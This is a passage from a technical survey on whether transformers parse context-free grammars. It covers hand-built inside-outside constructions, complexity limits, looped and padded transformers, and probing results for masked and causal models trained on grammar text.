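A simple intervention would replace each head's attention weights in a trained cfg3 model with that head's average weight at each distance. This would remove boundary-based attention but keep position-based attention. The increase in KL divergence would measure how much the model relies on boundary-based attention.

A more specific test would block a single link, such as the one from token 10 to token 4 in the example. If the network uses that link to combine an 11 with a 12, a probe should no longer find the 13 at token 10 but still find the 12. Blocking an equally strong link to a token inside a phrase should affect the probe's result much less.

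Experimenters could test the combination step by swapping one stored result for another. In cfg3f, the tokens 3 3 can form a 9 and 1 2 can form an 8. The grammar has the rules 12 → 9 8 and 11 → 8 8. In a string that begins 3 3 1 2, they could replace the middle-layer hidden state at the second token with the state from a string where an 8 ends at that position. If the network combines stored results, it should then represent the phrase ending at the fourth token as an 11 instead of a 12, and its next-token probabilities should change to match. If the network works directly from the four tokens, the swap should have little effect.

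None of these tests involves the false candidates, which matter most for distinguishing dynamic programming from other methods. Testing them would require a prefix with two possible analyses, such as the first six tokens of the example. The grammar gives the exact next-token probabilities under each analysis, and the correct prediction is a weighted average of the two. If the network stores both candidates, removing one from the hidden states should shift its prediction to the probabilities for the other.

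The swap and the removal of a candidate would also work on the model with uniform averages. If that model responded in the same way, dynamic programming in these networks would not depend on boundary-based attention.

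## Transformers built by hand to parse

The attention experiments don't settle whether a trained transformer runs a dynamic program. Other researchers have started from the algorithm, choosing a transformer's weights by hand and proving that the resulting network parses. Such a construction shows that suitable weights exist in a network of a certain size, but not that training finds them or that a smaller network couldn't parse in another way.

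A trained network can fall far short of what its architecture can express. Jerad and colleagues cite proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers can recognize palindromes and balanced brackets of two types, under idealized assumptions about attention and numerical precision. When they trained fixed-depth transformers to tell strings in these languages from other strings, the best of five runs reached only 68% accuracy on palindromes and 83% on brackets.

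### Computing inside values with attention

Zhao and colleagues built a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm for any PCFG, on strings of up to n tokens. In their grammars, each nonterminal produces either pairs of nonterminals or single words, never both. The toy grammar used as an example here, S → S S and S → a, breaks this rule, but the arithmetic is the same.

The hidden state at position i has a slot for the inside value of every nonterminal over every span that starts or ends at i. It also has matching slots for outside values and n numbers that mark the position. Before the first layer, only the slots for the token itself are filled, with the probabilities P(A → xᵢ).

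This layout suits the inside recursion because every split of the span from i to j gives a left part that starts at i and a right part that ends at j. The hidden states at i and j therefore already contain everything needed to compute the span's inside value.

Layer ℓ computes the inside values of all spans of ℓ + 1 tokens. For each nonterminal A, one head at position i attends to position i + ℓ, and a second head stores the same kind of result at the other end of the span. Before any further processing, an attention score is a weighted sum of products, where each product takes one number from the hidden state at i and one from the hidden state at j. The inside recursion has the same form. If the weights are A's rule probabilities, the score is the inside value itself:

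score(i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j) = α(A, i, j), summed over all rules A → B C and all split points k

For the string "aaa", two layers are enough:

1. In layer 1, position 1 attends to position 2. The score is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, the inside value of tokens 1 and 2. Position 2 attends to position 3 with the same result.
2. In layer 2, position 1 attends to position 3. Position 1 holds 0.6 for token 1 and 0.144 for tokens 1 and 2, while position 3 holds 0.6 for token 3 and 0.144 for tokens 2 and 3. The score is 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.144 + 0.144 × 0.6) = 0.06912, the probability of the whole string.

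Standard attention would lose the value 0.06912 because its softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If position 1 attended only to position 3, the weight would be 1 whatever the score. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace softmax with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The position markers add a large negative number to the score of every pair at the wrong distance, so ReLU sets those scores to zero. The head writes the remaining score into the hidden state.

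The theorem thus applies to a variant of BERT's architecture, not BERT itself. It also assumes exact arithmetic. In Jumelet and Zuidema's English grammar, where the best causal perplexity is about 183, a typical 25-token sentence has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷, which is too small for the standard 32-bit floating-point format. A practical version would have to rescale the values.

### Computing outside values

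After n − 1 layers, the transformer has computed every inside value. The next layer prepares for the second pass by setting the outside value of the start symbol over the whole string to 1 and copying inside values to neighboring positions. The copying is necessary because a span's sibling lies just beyond the span's edge, so the sibling's inside value is stored one position too far away.

The last n − 1 layers compute the outside values, starting with the longest spans and ending with single tokens. For the span covering tokens 1 and 2 of "aaa", position 1 holds the outside value of the whole string, which is 1, and position 2 now holds a copy of the inside value of token 3, which is 0.6. The score between the two positions is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24, the correct outside value for the span.

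A nonterminal may be the left or the right child of its parent, and the two cases need separate heads. This version also stores every value at both ends of the span, so each nonterminal needs four heads. For a grammar with N nonterminals, Theorem 3.1 gives a transformer with 2n − 1 layers, 4N heads per layer and hidden states of (4N + 1)n numbers.

Theorem 3.2 reduces the number of heads to N and the width to 2Nn + 1, with the same number of layers. The construction stores each inside value only at the span's last token and each outside value only at the span's first token. To compute an inside value, the last token attends to every possible split point at once. Each attention weight is the contribution of one split, and the head adds these contributions by summing over positions. In "aaa", position 3 attends to positions 1 and 2 with a weight of 0.03456 each. These weights are the probabilities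 of the two parse trees, and they add up to 0.06912.

This version must select the values for spans of the right length. Vectors that depend on the distance between two tokens subtract 1 from every stored value except those for the right length. No probability exceeds 1, so ReLU then sets the unwanted values to zero. The same method lets a single head handle both outside cases, with left siblings at the positions before the span and right siblings at those after it.

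The attention pattern in Theorem 3.2 resembles the boundary-based attention in the cfg3 models. In both, the end of a phrase attends to the end of the phrase's left part. In Theorem 3.2, it also attends to every false split that the grammar allows locally, with a weight equal to that split's probability. The cfg3 measurements used boundaries from the true tree, so they did not test whether those models also attend to false splits.

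### The best possible masked predictions

The inside-outside algorithm also solves the task on which masked models are trained. Zhao and colleagues prove that, on text from a PCFG, no predictor can achieve a lower average loss than one based on this algorithm. For a single hidden token at position i, the best prediction is the exact conditional probability of each word, which the proof derives in three steps:

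1. In any parse tree, exactly one nonterminal A produces the token at position i. If that token is w, the tree's probability is P(A → w) times the probability of the rest of the tree. The total probability of all possible rests is the outside value β(A, i, i), which does not depend on w.
2. The probability of the string with w at position i is therefore Σ P(A → w) · β(A, i, i), summed over all A.
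3. Dividing by the sum of this quantity over all words gives the conditional probability. For each A that produces words, the probabilities P(A → w) add up to 1, so the divisor is the sum of the outside values of these nonterminals.

Jumelet and Zuidema's formula for the best masked perplexity has the same form. The divisor must leave out nonterminals that produce only phrases, but the formula in Zhao and colleagues' proof lacks this restriction.

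Suppose the outside values at a hidden position are 0.003 for a noun, 0.001 for an adjective and zero for everything else. The hidden word is then a noun with probability 75%. If "light" makes up 2% of nouns and 4% of adjectives, the best prediction gives "light" a probability of 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%.

Masked models usually train with about 15% of the tokens hidden at once. The proof covers this case by treating the mask as an extra word in the grammar. Every nonterminal that produces words produces the mask with probability 0.15, and its other words with 0.85 times their original probability. The masked strings follow this modified PCFG exactly, so the same algorithm gives the best prediction at each mask.

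The theorem identifies the best predictions, but any other calculation that gives the same probabilities would have the same loss. The final formula also uses outside values only for single tokens, so a model could make the best predictions without storing a parse tree or a posterior for any longer span. Zhao and colleagues see the theorem as a reason to expect that training encourages a model to use the algorithm or compute the same quantities, which they tested with probes. They leave causal models for future work. A causal model needs the total probability of all strings that begin with a given prefix, which the outside values of a complete string do not supply.

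### Shrinking the construction for English

The Penn Treebank grammar described earlier has 1,600 nonterminals, so even the smaller construction needs 1,600 heads per layer. For 25-token sentences, it also needs hidden states of 80,001 numbers. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads and the size of the hidden states by computing only part of the algorithm.

Most of the grammar's nonterminals are rare, so they kept only the 20 most frequent ones that produce phrases. Of the 720 that produce words, they computed outside values for the 45 most frequent. They still needed inside values, but only for the 268 word-producing nonterminals that the 20 phrase nonterminals can expand into.

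A second step reduced the number of heads to 15. Within a layer, the heads for different nonterminals differ only in the rule probabilities they apply, so one head can compute a weighted sum of several nonterminals' inside values as easily as a single value. Because inside values for different nonterminals tend to vary together, 15 well-chosen sums are enough to approximate all 20 values. Zhao and colleagues chose the sums separately for each span length, using the main patterns of correlation among the posteriors of the 20 nonterminals. Using the same sums for all lengths gave worse results.

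To measure the loss, they ran each version on real Penn Treebank sentences. For each sentence, they built the tree whose spans had the highest total score, giving each span the score of its most probable nonterminal. They also measured masked perplexity on 200 sentences generated from the grammar.

| Phrase nonterminals | Heads for phrase nonterminals | F1 per sentence | Masked perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
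| All | One each | 78.77 | 50.80 |
| 40 | 40 | 75.43 | 54.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 71.91 | 55.16 |
| 20 | 15 | 71.33 | 55.52 |
| 20 | 10 | 65.31 | 57.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 60.32 | 59.57 |

With 15 heads, the parsing score falls from 78.77 to 71.33, a relative loss of 9.45%. It is still far above the score of less than 40% for a trivial method that always branches to the right. With ten heads, compressing 20 nonterminals works better than keeping only ten. (The theorem that summarizes these results gives an 8.6% rise in perplexity, but that is the figure before compression. With 15 heads the rise is 9.3%. If F1 is computed over all spans together instead of sentence by sentence, the parsing loss is 10.1%.)

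The reduced transformer has 2n + 1 layers, because it computes the outside values of the 45 word-producing nonterminals in three layers of 15 heads each instead of one large layer. Its width is 275 + 40n. The following table gives the sizes for 25-token sentences.

| Network | Layers | Heads per layer | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.1 | 49 | 6,400 | 160,025 |
| Theorem 3.2 | 49 | 1,600 | 80,001 |
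| Reduced version | 51 | 15 | 1,275 |
| BERT | 12 | 12 | 768 |

Only the number of heads is close to BERT's, and even that similarity is overstated, because a head in the construction can compare vectors as wide as the whole hidden state, whereas each of BERT's 12 heads compares vectors of 64 numbers.

The model also has to be large enough for the longest sentence, and 25 tokens is only the average length. A 50-token sentence needs 101 layers and a width of 2,275. Zhao and colleagues say they do not know how to reduce the number of layers to BERT's, but they consider their layer count acceptable because GPT-3 has 96. By their formula, 96 layers can handle sentences of up to 47 tokens.

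The savings depend on most nonterminals in the English grammar being rare. The cfg3 grammars already have few nonterminals, but their strings are up to 729 tokens long, for which Theorem 3.2 requires 1,457 layers. GPT-2 learned these grammars with 12 layers, so it must use a different method or a version of this one that needs far fewer layers.

### Following the levels of a layered grammar

A layered grammar allows a shorter calculation because the nonterminals at each level depend only on the symbols one level below. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* uses this to construct a causal transformer whose number of layers grows with the depth of the grammar instead of the length of the string. For a grammar with d rounds of rules, the transformer has d attention layers followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers.

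The construction deals with each possible tree shape separately. A tree shape is the branching pattern without the symbols, so it determines where every phrase begins and ends. For a given shape:

1. A head whose weights depend only on position collects the symbols that belong to one phrase and combines them into a number that identifies the sequence.
2. A feed-forward network matches this number against a memorized list of rules and writes the parent symbol into a new slot.
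3. The next layer does the same one level higher.
4. After the top level, the additional feed-forward layers work back down. They determine which nonterminals can come next at each level and, finally, which tokens.

The layered toy grammar from the first section, used here as an example, has the rules R → P Q, P → a b or a b c, and Q → c a or a b. The construction requires all the rules of a symbol to have the same length, so P must be split into two symbols, one for each length. The grammar then has two tree shapes and two rounds of rules, so the construction uses two attention layers with two heads, 17 feed-forward layers, and hidden states of four numbers.

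After the prefix "abc", the shape with a three-token P has a complete P, so the next token starts a Q and is "c" or "a". In the shape with a two-token P, the "c" has begun a Q that only an "a" can complete. The network combines the two results and allows "a" and "c". The true probabilities are two thirds for "a" and one third for "c", but the theorem guarantees only that other tokens receive almost no probability. A network that gave "a" and "c" equal probability would still satisfy the theorem. The construction therefore ensures validity, as measured earlier, but not a low KL divergence.

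How well the assumptions match the layered experiments depends mainly on the number of tree shapes, since each one needs its own head in every layer:

- In the random hierarchy model with a fixed tree, there is one shape and every rule has the same length. The theorem applies directly, with one head per layer.
- In the varying-tree version, there are 12 shapes for two rounds of rules, 1,872 for three and about 6.6 billion for four. The shorter strings that Parley and colleagues used are within reach of the construction, once each symbol is split by rule length.
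- In cfg3f, as noted earlier, there are far too many shapes for GPT-2 to be using this method.

The number of shapes matters because the construction repeats its work for each one. Each calculation proceeds from the bottom up, as in CKY, but does not share results among trees as CKY does.

The construction differs from the experiments in two more ways. It fixes the attention weight for each pair of positions, which assumes that every string starts at the first position, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li cut their training windows at random places. It also omits softmax. The paper outlines a version with standard attention, in which head size would grow with context length.

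### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

Both constructions grow with the length of the string or the size of the grammar. Theorists have strong reasons to think some growth is unavoidable for context-free languages in general.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of parallel steps, however long its input. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a transformer can only solve problems in the complexity class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can count how many of their inputs are 1. The class NC¹, which contains TC⁰, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

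One problem that is as hard as any in NC¹ is to evaluate a logical formula such as "((1 or 0) and 1)", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The true formulas form a context-free language. A grammar for them needs a nonterminal T for true formulas and F for false ones:

T → 1, ( T and T ), ( T or T ), ( T or F ) or ( F or T )

F → 0, ( F or F ), ( F and F ), ( F and T ) or ( T and F )

With T as the start symbol, deciding whether a string belongs to the language means evaluating the formula. If a fixed-depth transformer could recognize this language at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The grammar is unambiguous, so the difficulty does not come from having several parse trees. Some regular languages, a simpler class than context-free languages, are just as hard.

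This limit applies only as strings grow without bound. The cfg3 languages are finite, so it does not rule out a 12-layer transformer that parses them perfectly. But it suggests that no fixed-depth transformer can parse a recursive grammar like this one at every length.

### Repeated layers and padding tokens

Jerad and colleagues remove the limit by letting the amount of looping and padding grow with the length of the input. Looping runs some of the layers repeatedly with the same weights, which gives the network more steps. Padding adds blank tokens after the string, each with its own hidden state, which gives the network more room for intermediate results. The width stays fixed, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' construction, where each position stores values for many spans.

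They prove that a transformer can recognize every context-free language with a number of loops proportional to log n and a number of padding tokens proportional to n⁶. The transformer is again idealized. Each head divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions and gives none to the rest. The transformer determines only whether a string is grammatical and does not compute probabilities.

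CKY in its usual order can take too many steps to fit in a logarithmic number of loops. In a string such as "((((a))))", each phrase contains the next, so the number of steps grows with the depth of nesting. The faster method uses partial trees with a gap. In this string, it can establish that the outer "((" and "))" form a valid phrase if the gap between them contains a phrase of the right type. It can check the inner part "((a))" at the same time, then combine the two results.

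The gaps let the method divide any tree into balanced pieces. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size (a theorem from 1869). Repeatedly cutting at such nodes takes about 2 log₂(2n) steps, or 22 for a string of 729 tokens.

The network needs so much padding because it has no way to determine in advance where to cut, so it tries every possibility in parallel. A partial tree with a gap is defined by the two ends of its span and the two ends of the gap, so there are on the order of n⁴ partial trees. Each can be cut at any of about n² inner spans, which brings the total to n⁶. Each padding token computes from its own position which combination it represents.

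For a 25-token string, n⁶ is about 244 million, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the grammar. This version also mixes heads that can attend to later tokens with heads that cannot. For a purely causal transformer, the proof requires n⁷ padding tokens, or about 6 billion.

Unambiguous grammars need far fewer padding tokens, about n³ (15,625 for a 25-token input), but the number of loops rises to the order of (log n)². The method works upward from single tokens and keeps a list of the spans it has confirmed. In each round, it links every unconfirmed span to any part that would complete it together with a sibling already on the list. A span is confirmed if a chain of these links leads from it to a confirmed span, so one round can add many layers of nesting. In an unambiguous grammar, there is at most one chain between any two spans, which makes the chains quick to check. The padding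 grows as n³ because each link joins two spans that share an endpoint, and so involves three positions.

The network needs even fewer resources if the grammar is also linear, meaning no rule produces more than one nonterminal. Palindromes have such a grammar. In a linear grammar, every sibling is a single token that the network can confirm from the start, so one round is enough. The network then needs about n² padding tokens and a number of loops proportional to log n. With causal attention only, the padding rises to n⁴ for unambiguous grammars in general and n³ for those that are also linear.

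Unambiguous here means free of global ambiguity. Local ambiguity, which makes the cfg3 grammars hard, does not affect these bounds.

Jerad and colleagues also trained small transformers with looping and with padding proportional to n. The largest improvement was on logical formulas in postfix notation, where the operator follows its operands, as in "1 0 or". The best fixed-depth model classified 67% of the strings correctly, and the best looped models classified 75% correctly, with or without padding. With the operators in their usual place, accuracy was 80% for fixed depth, 78% with looping and 81% with looping and padding. On palindromes, looping alone did not help, but looping with padding raised accuracy from 68% to 72%.

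The postfix result agrees with the theory in direction. Jerad and colleagues prove that looping without padding is enough to evaluate every postfix formula, so an idealized looped model can reach perfect accuracy with the right weights, while the trained model reached 75%.

The table below compares the constructions. In it, n is the length of the longest string, N is the number of nonterminals, d is the number of rounds of rules, and c is the number of tree shapes. The last three rows give growth rates, and the constructions in those rows allow some heads to attend to later tokens.

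| Construction | Assumptions | Result | Layers | Width | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-outside, Theorem 3.1 | Any PCFG; ReLU attention | All inside and outside values | 2n − 1 | (4N + 1)n | None |
| Inside-outside, Theorem 3.2 | Any PCFG; ReLU attention with relative positions | All inside and outside values | 2n − 1 | 2Nn + 1 | None |
| Inside-outside, reduced | Penn Treebank PCFG; ReLU attention with relative positions | Approximate values | 2n + 1 | 275 + 40n | None |
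| One head per tree shape | Layered grammar, one rule length per symbol; attention by position only | Valid next tokens | d attention layers and 5d + 7 feed-forward layers | cd | None |
| Looped, general | Any context-free language; idealized attention | Grammatical or not | log n | Fixed | n⁶ |
| Looped, unambiguous | Unambiguous grammar; idealized attention | Grammatical or not | (log n)² | Fixed | n³ |
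| Looped, unambiguous and linear | At most one nonterminal per rule as well; idealized attention | Grammatical or not | log n | Fixed | n² |

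## Span probabilities in masked language models trained on grammar text

Zhao and colleagues tested whether masked training leads a model to compute what the inside-outside algorithm computes. They trained RoBERTa models, a variant of BERT, from scratch on sentences from their English PCFG, then probed the hidden states for parse trees and span probabilities.

### Models, text and test settings

The training set had 10 million sentences. The main model had 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Other versions had 1, 3 or 6 layers, or 3 or 24 heads per layer.

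Each word in this text depends only on the nonterminal directly above it, so a model cannot learn that "drink" goes with "coffee", an association that a probe might otherwise use to guess that the two words belong to one phrase. These RoBERTa models were therefore trained on text without meaning, whereas Maudslay and Cotterell used nonsense sentences only to test models already trained on English.

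The experiments used three settings:

- Grammar text: the probe trains on 10,000 generated sentences and is scored on 2,000 new ones.
- Penn Treebank: the probe trains on 10,000 real sentences and is scored on a separate section of the treebank.
- Transfer: the probe trains on the generated sentences and is scored on the treebank section.

The RoBERTa models were trained only on grammar text in all three settings. A probe trained on real sentences could still learn which English words tend to go together, but the transfer setting rules this out.

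### Rebuilding a tree from relative depths

For trees, Zhao and colleagues mostly followed a 2020 method by Vilares and colleagues. For each pair of neighboring words, it finds the lowest node of the tree that covers both and counts how many levels that node is below the root. The depths for "the woman saw the dog" are as follows.

| Neighboring words | Lowest node covering both | Depth |
|---|---|---|
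| the, woman | Noun phrase | 1 |
| woman, saw | Sentence | 0 |
| saw, the | Verb phrase | 1 |
| the, dog | Noun phrase | 2 |

The probe predicts the change in depth at each word, which is −1 at "woman", +1 at "saw" and +1 at the second "the". Adding up these changes gives all the depths relative to the first. The smallest depth marks the main split, here between "woman" and "saw", and splitting each part the same way rebuilds the whole tree. This works for any binary tree because each internal node is the lowest common ancestor of exactly one pair of neighboring words.

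The probe takes as input the hidden states of the word and the end-of-sentence marker. One version is linear, and the other is a two-layer neural network with 16 hidden units. The table gives the sentence F1, in percent, from each model's best layer.

| Model | Grammar text, linear | Grammar text, two-layer | Treebank, two-layer | Transfer, two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 12 heads | 71.3 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
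| 12 layers, 24 heads | 70.8 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 67.2 |
| 6 layers, 12 heads | 71.2 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 66.6 |
| 3 layers, 12 heads | 70.0 | 72.6 | 70.2 | 66.2 |
| 1 layer, 12 heads | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 59.9 |
| 12 layers, 3 heads | 64.7 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 57.6 |
| Inside-outside algorithm | 81.6 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

(The paper prints 81.6 beside its transfer results, but the test sentences there come from the treebank, so 78.8 is the right comparison.)

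On grammar text, the 12-layer model's two-layer probe reaches about 90% of the exact algorithm's score. The transfer score is four points below the treebank score, which gives a rough limit on how much a probe gains from training on real sentences, whether through meaning or through other differences between the two kinds of text.

The hand-built transformers handle one span length per layer. The trained models cannot be doing this, because models with three layers do almost as well as models with twelve.

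The one-layer model's F1 is about nine points lower than the 12-layer model's, but its perplexity on new text is only 4% higher (110.6 against 106.7). Masked training therefore seems to reward the additional parse information only weakly. It is also unclear how close any of the models came to the best possible predictions. The exact algorithm's perplexity of 50.8 is for one hidden word per sentence, and Zhao and colleagues do not report the limit for the harder training task.

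### What three neighboring words reveal

At layer 0, before any attention, a word's vector contains only the word's identity and position. The two-layer probe scores 39.1 on these vectors for grammar text, about the same as a method that always branches to the right. The 12-layer model's score of 73.7 is about 35 points higher.

Three adjacent words account for about two thirds of that 35-point gain. When Zhao and colleagues gave the probe the layer-0 vectors of a word and its two neighbors, it scored 62.7 on grammar text, 63.9 on the treebank and 57.0 in the transfer setting. The one-layer model does only slightly better than this baseline.

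F1 overstates the power of local information because it counts every span equally and most spans are short. In a perfectly balanced binary tree, half of the spans cover two words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score in the seventies and still miss many long phrases. Their second experiment separates spans by length.

### Predicting span probabilities

For each span, the second probe predicts a number based on inside and outside probabilities:

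t(i, j) = max over A of α(A, i, j) · β(A, i, j), divided by the largest such value for any span in the sentence

The largest such value is always the probability of the whole sentence, so the target is the posterior of the span's most probable nonterminal.

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each span length, using the last layer's hidden states at the first and last words of the span. The table gives the correlation between predicted and exact values on treebank sentences.

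| Span length | 12 layers, linear | 12 layers, two-layer | 3 layers, two-layer | 1 layer, two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for. For the 12-layer model, this share falls from 77% at length 2 to 26% at length 10 for the linear probe, and from 86% to 59% for the two-layer probe. Some decline is expected because the probe's direct input comes only from the positions of the span's first and last words. Those two words make up all of a two-word span, but a ten-word span has eight more between them, and information about those eight can reach the probe only if attention has moved it to the ends.

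The widening gap between the probes has two possible explanations. The network may store inside and outside values separately, in which case the probe has to multiply them, and a linear probe cannot. A linear probe could fail for this reason even on the smaller hand-built transformer, which stores inside values at a span's last word and outside values at its first. Alternatively, the two-layer probe may be computing part of the answer itself from simpler information, such as where smaller phrases begin and end.

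A probe can also achieve a high correlation without the hidden states containing graded probabilities. Most spans have a probability near zero, so a probe can do well by picking out the few likely phrases. Zhao and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values. For the two-layer probe, these were 0.71 at length 2, 0.59 at length 5 and 0.43 at length 10. They attribute the lower figures to the many spans near zero, whose order is hard to predict. A better test would use only spans with intermediate probabilities, like the two-token spans of "aaa", where a posterior differs most from a yes-or-no judgment. The paper does not report results for these spans separately.

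A two-layer probe trained on grammar text did almost as well on the treebank as on new grammar text, so it did not depend on peculiarities of the generated sentences.

### Checking what the probes can learn by themselves

Two controls estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the network:

- Sensitivity is the probe's score on the layer of interest minus its score on layer 0. A large difference means that the network has added information the probe can use.
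- Selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, is the probe's score on the true labels minus its score on random ones. A small difference means that the probe is flexible enough to fit almost anything.

In the random labeling for the tree probe, each word in the vocabulary has a label of −1, 0 or 1 that stays the same in every sentence, so the probe can predict the labels only by memorizing the words. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the 12-layer model on treebank sentences.

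| Probe | Layer | True depth changes | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 60.6 | 75.8 | −15.2 |
| Linear | 6 | 80.3 | 60.8 | 19.5 |
| Linear | 12 | 79.9 | 60.8 | 19.1 |
| Two-layer | 0 | 61.6 | 86.1 | −24.5 |
| Two-layer | 6 | 81.5 | 65.3 | 16.2 |
| Two-layer | 12 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 8.9 |

At layer 0, the two-layer probe gets 86.1% of the random labels right, so it can memorize much of the vocabulary. At layer 6, it beats the linear probe by about one point on the true labels and by more than four on the random ones. Its small advantage in recovering trees could therefore come from memorization, which makes the linear probe's F1 of 71.3 the safer figure. Both probes gain about 20 points in accuracy between layers 0 and 6, so the network adds information about the tree.

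For span probabilities, the control assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every pair of words, and the probe predicts the number for the pair at the ends of a span.

| Span length | Linear, random labels | Linear, selectivity | Two-layer, random labels | Two-layer, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
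| 5 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

For ten-word spans, the linear probe predicts the random numbers better than the real probabilities, and the two-layer probe's correlation of 0.77 is only 0.09 above its score on the random numbers. These results don't show that the hidden states contain almost nothing about long spans, because memorizing word pairs should help far less with the real probabilities than with the random numbers. Whether ten words form a phrase depends on much more than the first and last words.

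Zhao and colleagues report that both probes do much worse on layer 0 than on layer 12, and that the two-layer probe is hardly better than the linear one at layer 0. Its extra flexibility helps only after the network has processed the sentence. The network must therefore compute something related to span probabilities, though this could be a simpler property from which the probe estimates them. Zhao and colleagues say that the models may use a mechanism quite unlike the inside-outside algorithm. They did not edit the hidden states to test whether the models' predictions depend on this information.

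### Masked and causal training on cfg3f

Allen-Zhu and Li reached a less favorable conclusion about masked training. They trained DeBERTa, a masked model with relative position encoding, at the same size as their causal models and with 15% of the tokens selected for prediction. The table shows ancestor probe results on cfg3f, in percent, for DeBERTa, the causal model with relative encoding, and the untrained network. The phrase lengths are estimates based on 2.5 symbols per rule.

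| | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average phrase length in tokens | 2.5 | 6 | 16 | 39 | 98 |
| DeBERTa (masked) | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Relative (causal) | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa does slightly better than the causal model at levels 5 and 4 but much worse near the root. At level 2, it eliminates only 28% of the untrained network's errors, compared with the causal model's 79%.

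These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who tested spans of up to ten words in sentences averaging 25 words. Phrases of about that length belong to levels 5 and 4 of cfg3f, where DeBERTa does well. The phrases it has trouble with are mostly longer than a whole sentence from the English grammar. The scoring also differs, because F1 gives very little weight to the few long spans near the root, whereas the ancestor probe is scored separately at each level. A weak probe is unlikely to explain DeBERTa's low scores, since the ancestor probe combines hidden states from the whole string and the RoBERTa probes use only two at a time.

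Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that masked training does little to make a model learn the upper levels of the grammar, because the model can guess a hidden token by matching patterns in the nearest 20 or so tokens. A causal model at the end of a long phrase has to predict how the next one begins, which depends on the upper levels, whereas a masked model usually has that beginning in its input. Consistent with this explanation, DeBERTa's accuracy drops from phrases of about 16 tokens to phrases of about 39.

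They did not test this explanation, however, and their results on easier grammars show that it is incomplete. Strings from cfg3b and cfg3i have as many levels as those from cfg3f and are typically longer. Nearby tokens should be at least as useful for guessing a hidden token in these strings, yet the probe recovers ancestors from DeBERTa with at least 99% accuracy at every level. The ambiguity of cfg3f must therefore matter too, probably because it makes the upper levels much harder to work out, while knowing them improves the masked predictions only slightly.

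Too little training is another possible cause. A causal model learns from its prediction at every token, while DeBERTa learns from predictions at only about 15% of tokens. If DeBERTa also processed 4.9 billion tokens, as the description of the training implies, it learned from about 0.7 billion predictions, and more training might have improved it. The masked models of Jumelet and Zuidema stopped improving early, which is evidence against this explanation, but their sentences had at most 25 tokens.

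An exact calculation could test the explanation based on nearby tokens. For a hidden token in a cfg3f string, one could compare the best possible prediction from the whole string with the best possible prediction from the nearest 20 tokens. The average difference in loss would be the most that more distant context could lower a masked model's loss. If it were close to zero, representing the levels near the root would barely lower the loss of even a perfectly trained masked model.

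## How parse structure forms during training and across layers

Most of the probing results so far come from the last layers of fully trained models. Allen-Zhu and Li also ran their ancestor probe on every layer and at regular intervals during training. The probe could read the levels near the root only later in training and from deeper layers than the levels near the tokens.

The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent during training. (The original table does not name its grammar, but its final values match those for cfg3f.)

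| Position encoding | Training steps | Level 6 (nearest the tokens) | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 (nearest the root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0 | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Absolute | 2,500 | 99.5 | 84.2 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| Absolute | 10,000 | 100 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| Absolute | 25,000 | 100 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| Absolute | 100,000 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
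| Relative | 2,500 | 100 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Relative | 10,000 | 100 | 97.1 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 83.4 |
| Relative | 25,000 | 100 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Relative | 100,000 | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |

Raw accuracies partly obscure the order in which the levels improve, because the untrained network already scores well near the root. After 2,500 steps, the absolute model has made 98% of its eventual gain over the untrained network at level 6, 72% at level 5, 25% at level 4, and at most 3% at levels 3 and 2. The relative model improves in the same order, but much faster.

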